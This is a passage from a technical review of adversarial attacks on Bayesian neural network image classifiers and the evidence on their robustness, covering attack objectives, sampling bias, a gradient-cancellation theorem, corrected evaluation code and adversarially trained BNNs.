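An attacker who maximises the average loss picks A, because network 2 is so confidently wrong under A that its loss of 3.51 dominates the average. This attack fails because A barely affects network 1, which keeps the average prediction correct. An attacker who maximises the loss of the average prediction instead picks B, which makes that prediction wrong.

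The gradients of the two losses differ in the same way. At A, a small change in network 2's score for the true label affects the average loss 97 times as much as the same change in network 1's score. For the loss of the average prediction, the factor is about 3. An attack on the average loss therefore mostly increases the loss of networks that it has already fooled.

Feng and colleagues call the average-loss attack weaker for convex losses and recommend attacking $L_{\text{pred}}$. Jensen's inequality alone doesn't prove this, because it compares the two losses at the same perturbation, while each loss may be maximised by a different one. A better argument for attacking $L_{\text{pred}}$ is that the network classifies by its averaged prediction. With two classes, $L_{\text{pred}}$ exceeds $\ln 2$ exactly when that classification is wrong, whereas $L_{\text{avg}}$ can be far above $\ln 2$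 when it is right, as at A. With more classes, Robey and colleagues' objection to attacking cross-entropy applies to $L_{\text{pred}}$ too. An approximate gradient search could also happen to work better on $L_{\text{avg}}$ for some images. How much the choice matters depends on how strongly the sampled networks disagree.

### Sampling noise, bias and cost

For a large network, nobody can compute either expectation exactly, so an attack estimates it from $S$ draws of the weights. The gradient of the average loss is easy to estimate because its sampled version is correct on average for any $S$, even $S = 1$.

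The loss of the average prediction, $L_{\text{pred}}$, is harder to estimate because the sampled average is inside a logarithm. By Jensen's inequality, the expected value of $-\ln\frac{1}{S}\sum_s p(y\mid x+\delta,w_s)$ is at least $L_{\text{pred}}$. With one draw, this expected value equals the average loss, so an attacker who uses a single draw per step maximizes the average loss even if they intend to attack the averaged prediction.

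In the example, the expected sampled loss at A is 1.76 with one draw, 1.22 with two, 0.98 with three and 0.87 with four. At B it is always 0.92, because the networks agree there. The attacker therefore needs at least four draws per step for the sampled loss to be higher at B than at A on average.

The estimate is also noisy, and under an ℓ∞ budget PGD uses only its sign. Suppose one pixel's gradient has a mean of 0.3 across networks and a standard deviation of 1, with roughly Gaussian noise. One draw gives the wrong sign 38% of the time, ten draws 17%, and 100 draws about 0.1%. FGSM has no later step to correct these errors. PGD with new draws at each step partly averages them out. With one draw per step, 62% of steps are in the right direction, so over 40 steps the pixel moves a net distance of about nine steps in that direction on average, unless it reaches the limit of the budget first.

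Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*, give the same explanation for why PGD with a single draw per step is surprisingly strong. They suggest that ten such steps are comparable to sampling the posterior ten times. Drawing again at each step reduces the noise but does not remove the bias of a one-draw objective.

An attack with $K$ steps and $S$ draws per step takes $K\times S$ gradient computations per image, and restarts multiply this by the number of runs. Feng and colleagues use 40 steps and ten draws, or 400 computations, and found no need for more draws. This is practical for evaluation, but adversarial training repeats the attack at every update. Seven-step PGD with ten draws per step needs 70 gradient computations for the attack and one for the weight update, while a deterministic network needs eight in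 total.

In *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, Däubener and Fischer (2022) report that more draws strengthen an attack but cannot entirely remove the effect of randomness. They derive a sufficient condition for a prediction to withstand a given sample-based attack. They also explain why the number of draws used for prediction doesn't influence robustness, and why robustness tends to be higher when the gradient varies more between draws and its average has a smaller norm. Both properties make the attacker's gradient estimate less reliable. They can therefore raise measured robustness without removing any adversarial examples, which is a form of gradient masking.

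### Cheaper attacks and attacks without gradients

Däubener and colleagues save computation by attacking a single deterministic network whose weights are the posterior means. Their attack, MEAN, runs FGSM on this network and then tests the altered image on the full BNN. On MNIST it was about as strong as FGSM averaged over five posterior draws, and it took 88 milliseconds per batch instead of 366. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, it matched FGSM averaged over seven draws.

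But the mean network's prediction differs from the average prediction over sampled weights, so a thorough search on the mean network can find perturbations that work only on that network. Däubener and colleagues found that PGD on the mean network overfitted to it and did worse against the BNN than FGSM. Sampled PGD with several draws per step was usually stronger than MEAN but much slower. When they attacked 30% of the training batches, an MNIST run took 134 seconds with MEAN and 1,067 seconds with ten-draw PGD. They suggest using MEAN to compare many candidate models early on and a stronger attack for the final one.

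Some networks were so confident that the cross-entropy gradient vanished, so the attacks on them used a loss based on the logits instead. Feng and colleagues advise evaluators to monitor the gradients for this reason. If a BNN still withstands PGD at a large budget, they recommend attacking either a deterministic network built from the posterior or a few fixed draws from it.

Some attacks avoid the BNN's gradients altogether. Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2021), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, tried three approaches:

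- Estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and observing how the prediction changes.
- Train an ordinary network to copy the BNN's predictions, then attack the copy with gradients.
- Run a genetic algorithm. It starts from random perturbations within the budget, keeps those with the higher loss in random pairings, combines and mutates the survivors, and repeats.

On MNIST networks sampled with HMC, the genetic algorithm was up to 40% more effective than PGD, and the copied network was also considerably more effective. On Fashion-MNIST, the genetic algorithm was up to 30% more effective than PGD on HMC networks, but PGD was the strongest attack on networks with cruder posterior approximations.

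The PGD baseline was weak, with only five steps and one restart. It also averaged the gradients of the individual losses, whereas the genetic algorithm scored its candidates on the averaged prediction. The comparison therefore changed the objective as well as the search method, and the gap may not mean that gradients are useless on HMC networks. Even this short PGD attack took a lot of computation. Yuan and colleagues equate it, at 100 draws per step, to 1,000 steps on a deterministic network.

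### Attacking the uncertainty

A system can also reject a BNN's prediction when its predictive entropy, the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction, is above a threshold. Perturbation B would probably fail against such a system, because probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60 have an entropy of 0.673, close to the two-class maximum of 0.693. To succeed, an attacker has to raise the wrong label's probability enough to bring the entropy below the threshold. If a further change lowered the true label's probability to 0.10, the entropy would fall to 0.325.

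Feng and colleagues designed a two-stage attack for this purpose, PGD+:

1. Take the network's prediction on the clean image as the label, so that the attack doesn't need the true one.
2. Run 40 steps of PGD that raise the loss of the averaged prediction for this label.
3. From the resulting image, run another 40 steps that lower the predictive entropy.
4. Throughout both stages, keep the image within the budget around the original.

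Each step averages over ten draws of the weights, so the attack takes 800 gradient computations per image. It targets the label before the entropy because lowering the entropy of a correctly classified image would usually make the network more confident in the correct label. Feng and colleagues found PGD+ stronger than an 80-step attack on the label alone or on a weighted mix of label and entropy. For one dropout network whose gradients became very small, they replaced the first stage with an attack on the same network with dropout switched off.

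Entropy was tested as a way to detect attacked images in a mix of equal numbers of clean and attacked images. The most uncertain images were rejected first, and the accuracy on the remaining images was averaged over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and a detector that rejects all the clean images first 12.5%. On MNIST, the second stage lowered the score of function-space variational inference from 38.8% under ordinary PGD to 17.5%, and that of a mean-field Gaussian from 35.3% to 20.3%. The score for HMC changed little, falling from 63.2% to 60.2%, and stayed above that of random rejection. The score for Monte Carlo dropout rose slightly, from 24.6% to 27.3%.

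On CIFAR-10, the second stage changed the scores by about three points at most, because ordinary PGD had already reduced them to around 20%. An attack on the label alone often produces a confident wrong prediction, even without explicitly minimizing the entropy.

An attacker may also want to raise the entropy so that the system rejects ordinary inputs, or lower it on images from outside the known classes so that the system accepts them.

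### Attacks on any summary or on the whole predictive distribution

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, generalise these aims to both classification and regression. Their first attack targets a point summary of the prediction, meaning any quantity that is an average over the posterior predictive. The attacker chooses a function $g(x',y)$ of the altered input and the outcome, and a target value $G^*$ for its average:

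$$\min_{x'}\;\|\mu(x')-G^*\|_2^2,\qquad \mu(x')=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y\mid x',D)}\big[g(x',y)\big]$$

With $g=y$, the attack shifts the predictive mean, and when $g$ is a profit function, it shifts the expected profit. The gradient, $2(\mu(x')-G^*)^\top\nabla\mu(x')$, is a product of two expectations. Estimating both from the same draws would generally bias the product, because their errors are correlated. Arce and colleagues remove this bias by using separate draws for each expectation.

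Their second attack makes the whole predictive distribution resemble a target distribution $\pi_A(y)$ by minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_A\,\|\,p(y\mid x',D))$. The gradient is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_A}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{w}[\nabla_{x'}p(y\mid x',w)]}{\mathbb{E}_{w}[p(y\mid x',w)]}\right]$$

where $w$ follows the posterior. If $\pi_A$ puts all its probability on one wrong label, the attack reduces to minimising the loss of the average prediction for that label. It therefore has the same sampling bias, since a ratio of two sampled averages is not correct on average.

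Arce and colleagues remove the bias with multi-level Monte Carlo. They write the exact gradient as the estimate from $M_0$ draws, plus the expected correction from doubling the draws, plus the correction from doubling them again, and so on without end. Each step picks one term at random, computes only that term and divides it by the probability of picking it. The result is correct on average, even though no step computes the whole sum. If the probability of picking level $\ell$ is proportional to $2^{-\tau\ell}$ with $\tau>1$, the expected number of draws per selected term is

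$$M_0\,\frac{1-2^{-\tau}}{1-2^{-(\tau-1)}}$$

This is about $2.2M_0$ at $\tau=1.5$. Dividing by small probabilities makes some estimates very large, so Arce and colleagues choose $\tau$ by trial to balance computation against variance. They compare their attacks mainly with one-step versions, which doesn't show how much the bias correction contributes.

One test of the attacks used a small BNN that predicts wine quality from 11 chemical measurements. In the scenario, a winery reports slightly false measurements to a rating agency. The first attack raised the expected value of a bottle from 1.4 to the target of 3 with an ℓ2 change of 0.5 in the measurements. The second attack aimed to double the predicted mean quality and quadruple the variance. With a change of 0.7, it raised the probability that the quality exceeds 7.5 from almost zero to over 0.9.

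One attack on classification targeted the entropy of a variational BNN trained on MNIST, with two hidden layers of ten neurons each. Normally the network's entropy is low on digits and higher on images of letters, which it has never seen. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attack raised the entropy on digits so much that entropy became nearly useless for recognising unfamiliar images. Lowering the entropy on letters was harder, but the same budget almost eliminated the difference in entropy between letters and digits. This budget is small, since the usual ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST allows an ℓ2 change of up to 8.4. The network is tiny, so the result may not carry over to larger ones.

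An attacker can raise epistemic uncertainty only if the perturbation budget allows inputs that the training data cover poorly. In a linear regression with 1,000 data points and constant noise, almost all the uncertainty was aleatoric, and changing the input barely affected it. The attack worked better with ten data points. It also worked with 1,000 points when the two input variables had a correlation of about 0.98, because the data then provided little information about inputs that broke the correlation.

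Arce and colleagues also tested attackers who don't know the posterior. On the wine network, an attacker who assumed the wrong architecture moved the expected value almost as well as one with full knowledge. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker with a third of the training data ended 0.73 from the target of 3. But in the simpler linear regression, an attacker with different data from the same source and a different prior never raised the predictive variance at any budget.

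## Are Bayesian neural networks robust without adversarial training?

Several groups have claimed that BNNs resist attacks without adversarial training. The best argument for this is a theorem by Carbone and colleagues that, in an idealised limit, the loss gradients of the sampled networks cancel on average, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow. They also reported that BNNs sampled with HMC still classified 97.0% of MNIST digits correctly under PGD. Feng and colleagues don't dispute the theorem, but they found errors in the code behind that figure and measured 2.19% after correcting them.

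### Why the gradients should cancel

If a pixel is black in every training image, the data carry no information about how a network should respond when that pixel lights up. A deterministic network keeps the response set by its random initial weights, and an attacker can exploit it. A Bayesian network's posterior includes networks that respond in opposite directions. These fit the data equally well, so if the prior gives them equal probability, the posterior does too, and their average response is zero.

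The theorem extends this idea from one pixel to every direction in which the data never vary. The data manifold is the set of inputs that the data distribution can produce, and usually it has far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. For almost every $x$ on the manifold, the theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p(w\mid D)}\big[\nabla_x L(x,y,w)\big]=0$$

It assumes the following:

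- The network is wide enough to represent any function the argument needs, and training has fully converged.
- The training data are unlimited, so every network in the posterior has zero loss on the whole manifold.
- The manifold is smooth almost everywhere.
- The prior is uninformative, so networks that fit equally well are equally probable.
- The average is over the exact posterior.

The proof splits the gradient into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. The part along the manifold is zero because the loss is zero everywhere on it. For the perpendicular part, Carbone and colleagues start with a network whose gradient at $x$ is $v$ and add a small function that is zero on the manifold and reverses the slope at $x$. A wide enough network can represent the sum, which fits the data just as well but has the gradient $-v$. The gradients of the two networks average to zero.

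This shows that every network has a partner with the opposite gradient, but cancellation also requires the networks with gradient $v$ to have the same total posterior probability as those with gradient $-v$. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) describe the earlier cancellation result as a conjecture and prove a version of it using a different argument.

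Their proof uses the fact that an infinitely wide BNN with independent Gaussian priors behaves like a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The average prediction of a trained Gaussian process has the form

$$m(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,K(x,x_i)$$

where the $x_i$ are the training inputs, the kernel $K$ measures similarity, and the coefficients $\alpha_i$ do not depend on $x$. Suppose the kernel is a function $g$ of the inner product $x^\top x_i$. In a direction $u$, the slope of each term is then proportional to $g'(x^\top x_i)\,u^\top x_i$. If all the data lie in a flat subspace and $u$ is perpendicular to it, $u^\top x_i$ is zero for every training input, so the slope of the average prediction is zero too. The kernels of wide networks also depend on the lengths of the inputs, but to first order a perpendicular step doesn't change those.

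This version does not need unlimited data or zero loss, but it requires the manifold to be flat, because a direction perpendicular to a curved manifold at $x$ may not be perpendicular to distant training inputs. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the result to hold approximately when distant inputs have little influence on the prediction. The result also covers only the perpendicular part of the gradient, so an imperfect classifier can still have a gradient along the manifold that an attacker can use.

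A small regression experiment supports the theorem. The inputs all lay on one line in a plane, so Bortolussi and colleagues could directly measure the slope perpendicular to the data. With 512 hidden neurons, the average perpendicular slope was 0.123 for an ordinary network and between 0.013 and 0.048 for BNNs sampled with HMC, depending on the assumed noise. With 16 neurons, it was 0.434 for the ordinary network and between 0.056 and 0.113 for the BNNs. The slopes of the individual networks still varied, which is consistent with the theorem.

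### What a zero average gradient leaves open

The theorem concerns the slope at a clean input, but an attacker can move a finite distance from it. For example, two equally likely networks in a two-class problem might give the true label log-odds of $1+10\delta-20\delta^2$ and $1-10\delta-20\delta^2$ when a normally black pixel changes by $\delta$. At $\delta=0$ the slopes are 10 and −10, which average to zero, and both networks give the true label a probability of 73%. At $\delta=0.3$ the log-odds are 2.2 and −3.8, which correspond to probabilities of 90% and 2%. These average to 46%, so the averaged prediction is the wrong label.

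FGSM would fail here because it computes its gradient at the clean image, where the average gradient is exactly zero. PGD usually starts from a random point. From $\delta=0.05$, where the average loss rises with $\delta$, it would move towards the error. Even when all the theorem's assumptions hold, it therefore gives little protection against an attack that starts off the manifold.

A real BNN also averages a finite number of networks. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, as on MNIST, and the slope of the true label's log-odds with respect to each pixel has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 across the posterior. Averaged over 100 stored networks, the slope for a pixel is typically about 0.08 in size. An attacker who knows these networks can use the sign of each averaged slope to choose which way to change the pixel. Changing every pixel by 0.1 then lowers the average log-odds by 0.1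 × 784 × 0.08 = 6.3, which is more than the log-odds of 4.6 that correspond to a probability of 99%. Averaging makes the attack ten times weaker, but the small effects still add up over 784 pixels. If the BNN drew new networks for each prediction, the attacker could not use the signs in this way.

Carbone and colleagues recognised part of this problem. They pointed out that FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny average gradient could allow a successful attack if its signs were meaningful. They also said that no rigorous test can measure how close a real network is to the limit.

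Approximate posteriors weaken the argument further. A mean-field Gaussian often covers the region around one good setting of the weights. If the network at the Gaussian's centre has a large perpendicular gradient $v$, most draws will have a gradient near $v$, and the network with the opposite gradient $-v$ may lie in a distant region outside the approximation. Drawing more networks reduces the sampling noise but leaves the average near $v$. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that variational inference comes with no guarantee, although they hoped it would protect networks in practice.

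### The experiments behind the claim

Carbone and colleagues tested whether the effect holds in real networks by attacking 500 images per dataset with a budget of 0.1, averaging the gradient over 250 posterior samples. As a control, they changed each pixel by +0.1 or −0.1 at random. The table gives the remaining accuracy.

| Dataset and inference method | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
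| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

Random noise did more damage than PGD in three of the four rows. Carbone and colleagues concluded that vanishing gradients make the attacks ineffective. But every random perturbation in the control was within the budget, so a working PGD attack should have found perturbations at least as harmful. Two years earlier, Athalye and colleagues had listed random sampling beating a gradient attack as a warning sign of gradient masking. The table is better evidence that the attack was failing than that the networks were robust.

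In a larger comparison, Carbone and colleagues trained more than 1,000 BNNs with different settings. Among those sampled with HMC, the more accurate networks were more robust to FGSM, and wider networks tended to be more robust, as the theorem would suggest. Among those trained with variational inference, the more accurate networks tended to be less robust, as in ordinary training. They measured robustness by how far FGSM moved the predicted probabilities, so these results also depend on FGSM having usable gradients.

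A revised version of the paper by Bortolussi and colleagues reports lower figures. At the same budget of 0.1 on MNIST, PGD failed on 86.4% of images for HMC, 50.8% for variational inference and 33.4% for an ordinary network. The HMC network had only 91.4% clean accuracy, compared with 98.4% for the ordinary one. The BNNs still ranked above the ordinary network in robustness, but Feng and colleagues consider the attack too weak because it still averages the gradients of the separate losses.

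Bortolussi and colleagues found that ZOO, an attack that needs no gradients from the network, was also less effective on BNNs. ZOO estimates each slope by changing the input slightly and comparing the outputs. If the output is flat near the image, or rounding makes it look flat, the estimate is also zero, so ZOO's weaker performance doesn't rule out gradient masking. The genetic algorithm of Yuan and colleagues, which doesn't rely on local slopes, had been more effective than a short PGD attack on HMC networks.

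### Errors in the earlier code

Feng and colleagues examined the public code of four papers that claimed some form of robustness for BNNs. All of it applied the softmax function twice. Softmax turns a network's scores into probabilities. A BNN averages probabilities, so its output has already been through softmax, but standard attack software is written for scores and applies softmax again. With ten classes, the second softmax lowers the true label's probability from 100% to 23% when the network is certain of it, and raises it from 0% to 9% when the network is certain of a wrong label. The loss used by the attack therefore varies only between 1.46 and 2.46.

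Feng and colleagues say that the second softmax weakens the attack. The compression alone may not explain much, because PGD under an ℓ∞ budget uses only the gradient's sign. The second softmax can change that sign only when there are more than two classes. It also changes how much each sampled network contributes when the attack averages their gradients.

The code of Carbone and colleagues had two further problems. It averaged the gradients of the networks' separate losses instead of attacking the loss of the averaged prediction. The networks also produced such large scores that rounding turned many gradients into zeros. For example, if one label's score is 200 above the others, the other probabilities are about $10^{-87}$, which standard 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. The gradient then vanishes, even though there may be adversarial examples near the input.

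To restore the gradients, Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while searching for the attack, then tested the resulting images on the original network. With 40 steps of PGD and the softmax error corrected, the results on MNIST were very different:

| Inference method | Clean, re-measured | FGSM, reported | FGSM, re-measured | PGD, reported | PGD, re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 95.89% | 96.0% | 11.62% | 97.0% | 2.19% |
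| Variational | 97.35% | 93.6% | 51.45% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The two sets of results may not be directly comparable, because the reported figures are for a budget of 0.1, whereas Feng and colleagues describe attacking these models with a budget of 0.3. The larger budget would account for some of the drop, since even the ordinary network of Bortolussi and colleagues kept 33.4% at 0.1. The new figures show that these BNNs fail at 0.3, the usual MNIST budget, but not how much of the original 97.0% would remain at 0.1 under a correct attack.

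Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2021) proposed a regularisation term to make BNNs more robust. Their code took each attack gradient from one randomly drawn network and used a PGD step size of at least 10,000. Because the projection cuts every change back to the budget, each step sent the pixels to either end of their allowed range, and the attack could hardly test any values in between. Feng and colleagues averaged predictions over 20 draws and reduced the step to a tenth of the budget. Accuracy under PGD then fell from 11.4% to 4.2% at a budget of 0.16, where the original paper claimed the largest benefit, and from 3.6% to 0.04% at 0.3.

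### How BNNs compare with ordinary networks

Errors in old code made the earlier evidence unreliable, but other BNNs could still be robust. To test this, Feng and colleagues trained BNNs with four inference methods and attacked them with 40-step PGD. The attack budgets were 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 networks had 18 layers, and the others were small convolutional networks.

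| Inference method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.26% | 21.44% | 0.57% | 6.73% | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.39% | 10.19% | 0.52% | 5.37% | 4.23% |
| Mean-field Gaussian | 99.21% | 2.60% | 0.64% | 5.50% | 5.25% |
| Function-space variational | 99.27% | 41.94% | 0.60% | 5.45% | 5.18% |
| None (ordinary network) | 99.34% | 37.18% | 1.10% | 8.02% | 4.74% |

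None of the four BNNs has a meaningful advantage over the ordinary network. It did slightly better than all of them on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, though every accuracy is below the 10% that guessing would give. A weak attack like FGSM can be misleading. Function-space inference looks 16 times as robust as the mean-field Gaussian under FGSM, but both have about 0.6% accuracy under PGD.

Every network fails at such large budgets, which could hide a real difference. Feng and colleagues therefore also tried smaller budgets and varied the prior, learning rate and length of training. At these budgets, robust accuracy depended strongly on the settings and the random seed, but BNNs still had no marked advantage. A comparison between one BNN and one ordinary network at a small budget can therefore easily come out either way by chance.

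Some earlier work had reached the same conclusion. In a 2021 thesis cited by Feng and colleagues, Blaas compared an HMC network with a deterministic one on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and found no difference in robustness.

### Can uncertainty reveal an attack?

A BNN that misclassifies an attacked image might at least be uncertain about it. *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017) tested this on MNIST with four kinds of BNN. Accuracy dropped quickly under FGSM, so the networks were not robust, but predictive entropy, mutual information and the disagreement between sampled predictions all rose sharply. Random noise had a similar effect on uncertainty, which suggested that the networks treat attacked images as unlike the training data. The paper concluded that BNNs could be used to detect attacks.

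In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) made the same case with a stronger attack and harder images. They used Monte Carlo dropout in a 50-layer network that distinguished cats from dogs, attacked it with ten-step PGD, and reported that epistemic uncertainty in particular helped detect the attacks. Feng and colleagues found two errors in this code besides the double softmax.

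The normalisation layers were in training mode, so they rescaled each image using the statistics of its batch. Since the code processed clean, attacked and noisy images in separate batches, the detector could use differences between the batches that would not be available for a single incoming image.

The other error affected the noisy images used as a control. Their pixel values ranged from 0 to 255, but the code clipped them to the range 0 to 1. Clipping erased most of the images' content and made them nearly identical, and the network was very certain about them. The detector accepted them and rejected both clean and attacked images, which made its overall performance look far too good. After the corrections, detection was no better than rejecting images at random, and epistemic uncertainty did no better than total uncertainty.

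Feng and colleagues then tested detection with their own BNNs, using the same score as for the PGD+ attack. A perfect detector gets about 87.5% on this score, and random rejection gets 50%. They also tested how well a network trained on digits recognises that pictures of clothing are not digits. In that test, they used PGD to change only the clothing pictures, with the aim of lowering the network's uncertainty about them.

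| Inference method | Attacked digits, FGSM | Attacked digits, PGD | Clothing, no attack | Clothing, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 86.7% | 63.2% | 83.9% | 47.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| Mean-field Gaussian | 75.0% | 35.3% | 83.9% | 18.0% |
| Function-space variational | 88.5% | 38.8% | 84.1% | 15.5% |

(A score can exceed 87.5% if the network still classifies some attacked images correctly.)

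The FGSM results are consistent with Rawat and colleagues' finding that uncertainty detects one-step attacks well. A single step often leaves the image where the sampled networks disagree, but 40 steps of PGD can move it to a point where they agree on the wrong label. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, with detection scores of 77% to 85% under FGSM and around 20% under PGD.

HMC did best against PGD in both tests, so a better approximation of the posterior may help with detection even though it doesn't help with accuracy. But on Fashion-MNIST, the HMC network's detection score under PGD was 47.7%, slightly worse than random rejection, and PGD+ lowered it to 41.3%.

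### Advice for testing a BNN

Feng and colleagues turned the errors they found into recommendations:

- Attack the loss of the averaged prediction, with the strongest attack that suits the model.
- Check that the code applies softmax only once.
- Fix the normalisation layers at test time, but keep dropout and other random components switched on.
- Watch the gradients throughout the attack, because they should never vanish when the target is accuracy.
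- Increase the budget to see whether the network fails. If it does, check for masked gradients. If it stays robust, attack a deterministic network with weights from the posterior, or a few fixed draws.
- If PGD fails, try a stronger standard test such as AutoAttack.
- Design the attack for the whole system, including its uncertainty threshold if it has one.

Most of these would also improve tests of ordinary networks. The first three address problems that are more likely with BNNs, because attack software usually assumes a single deterministic network that outputs scores.

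### How far the negative results reach

The BNNs that Feng and colleagues tested are far from the conditions of the theorem. They report that their HMC network had only about 100,000 parameters, and they used 10,000 training images to save memory. They say the robustness of larger HMC networks remains an open question. The 18-layer networks they tested with the other methods were no more robust.

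Their HMC sampling was also short. They discarded the first 100 samples and kept 100, with 20 simulation steps per sample, far fewer than Izmailov and colleagues used in their HMC run. Carbone and colleagues used ten steps per sample for the HMC networks in their main experiments. So neither side has clearly tested the exact posterior, and a defender of the theorem could argue that a much wider network with better sampling would be more robust.

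But Carbone and colleagues also predicted that accurate, expressive networks of practical size would be considerably protected, and the corrected attacks contradict this. Even in the limit, a zero average gradient at clean images would not rule out harmful perturbations further away. A BNN that has to withstand attacks therefore needs an additional defence, and adversarial training is the obvious candidate.

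## What happens when the attack is put inside the variational objective?

Liu and colleagues found in 2018 that a BNN trained on ordinary images had no defence against PGD, and Feng and colleagues confirmed this in 2024 with stronger attacks. Liu and colleagues' method, Adv-BNN, therefore maximises an ELBO in which an attacked image replaces each training image. On CIFAR-10, they reported robust accuracy 14 points higher than that of ordinary adversarial training. In later measurements with a better attack, the advantage shrank by about half on CIFAR-10 and nearly disappeared on a second dataset.

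### Adv-BNN step by step

The objective is the ELBO with a minimum inserted into the likelihood term:

$$\sum_i\,\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(y_i\mid x_i+\delta_i,w)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

The lowest expected log-likelihood is the highest average loss, so training against it is again a min-max problem. Because $\delta_i=0$ is always within the budget, the first term can't exceed its value on clean images, so the whole expression can't exceed the ordinary ELBO. Liu and colleagues describe it as an even looser lower bound on the evidence. It doesn't follow that a higher value brings $q$ closer to any posterior.

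The distribution $q$ is a mean-field Gaussian in which each weight has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma=\exp(s)$. The exponential keeps $\sigma$ positive whatever value training gives to $s$. The prior for each weight is a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, so the divergence has an exact formula, which sums the following over all the weights:

$$\ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+\mu^2}{2\sigma_0^2}-\frac12$$

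One training update works as follows:

1. Start the attack at the clean images.
2. Draw a set of weights from $q$, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the images, take one PGD step and project back into the budget.
3. Repeat step 2 until the attack has taken ten steps, with new weights each time.
4. Hold the attacked images fixed and draw weights once more, as $w=\mu+\exp(s)\circ\xi$ with standard Gaussian noise $\xi$.
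5. Compute the cross-entropy on the attacked images, add the divergence term, and update $\mu$ and $s$ by backpropagation.

If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to one weight, the gradient for its mean is also $g$, and the gradient for $s$ is $\sigma\xi g$. For example, if $\mu=0.1$, $\sigma=0.05$ and $\xi=1$, the sampled weight is 0.15. If $g=2$, the gradients are 2 for the mean and 0.1 for $s$, so a descent step lowers both. With $\xi=-1$ and the same $g$, the step would raise $s$ and widen the distribution. Over many draws, these changes to $s$ cancel if the loss is linear in the weight. If the loss curves upwards, as it does near a minimum, their net effect is to narrow the distribution. The divergence term counteracts this by pulling $\sigma$ back towards $\sigma_0$.

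For a small dataset or a large network, the divergence can be too strong a penalty, so Liu and colleagues multiply it by a factor $\alpha$ of at most 1. With $N$ training images, the loss becomes

$$-\frac1N\sum_i\log p(y_i\mid x_i+\delta_i,w)+\frac{\alpha}{N}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

They used $\alpha=1$ on CIFAR-10 and $\alpha=1/50$ on their other two datasets. Up to an overall scale, setting $\alpha=1/50$ is equivalent to counting every image 50 times. The 5,000 training images of STL-10, a set of larger colour photographs in ten classes, then count as 250,000. The resulting $q$ is narrower than the amount of data warrants, and networks sampled from it disagree less.

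### The reported results

Liu and colleagues trained with a budget of 8/256 (about 0.031) on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and 0.01 on ImageNet-143, a subset of ImageNet with 143 classes and 18,073 small training images. They tested with 20 steps of PGD in the ℓ∞ norm, again sampling new weights at every step for the random networks.

| Dataset | Test budget | Adversarial training | Adv-BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
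| CIFAR-10 | None | 80.3% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 31.1% | 45.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.07 | 10.3% | 18.6% |
| STL-10 | None | 63.2% | 59.9% |
| STL-10 | 0.035 | 27.4% | 37.6% |
| STL-10 | 0.07 | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet-143 | None | 48.7% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet-143 | 0.01 | 23.0% | 39.3% |
| ImageNet-143 | 0.02 | 7.5% | 24.6% |

They also measured how well attacks transfer between networks. An attack computed on an ordinary network and applied to a BNN without adversarial training had about 85% of the effect of an attack computed on the BNN itself, and the same was true in the other direction. Bayesian weights on their own therefore do little to change which perturbations succeed. Attacks transferred among the defended networks, including Adv-BNN and the adversarially trained deterministic network, were 50% to 60% as effective as attacks computed directly on the target.

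Their explanation for the gain starts from a first-order approximation, in which the worst-case loss is the clean loss plus $\epsilon$ times the size of the loss gradient. Adversarial training keeps that gradient small on the training images, but on complex datasets it remains large on test images. Random weights also limit the gradient, so combining them with adversarial training might improve generalisation. If this is right, the benefit is a form of regularisation, and a deterministic network with a different regulariser might have the same benefit.

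### One perturbation for all weights, or one for each

In Adv-BNN, the attacker chooses one perturbation for all the weights that $q$ might produce, so the loss is $\max_\delta\mathbb{E}_q[L]$. If the attacker could instead choose the worst perturbation for each setting of the weights, the loss would be $\mathbb{E}_q[\max_\delta L]$.

The first can never exceed the second. Whatever $\delta$ the attacker picks, each network's loss at $\delta$ is at most that network's own maximum, so the average loss at $\delta$ is at most the average of the maxima. For example, take two equally likely networks and two possible perturbations:

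| | Perturbation 1 | Perturbation 2 | Own worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of network A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Loss of network B | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

An attacker who must commit to one perturbation causes an average loss of 1.5, while an attacker who sees which network will make the prediction causes an average loss of 3.

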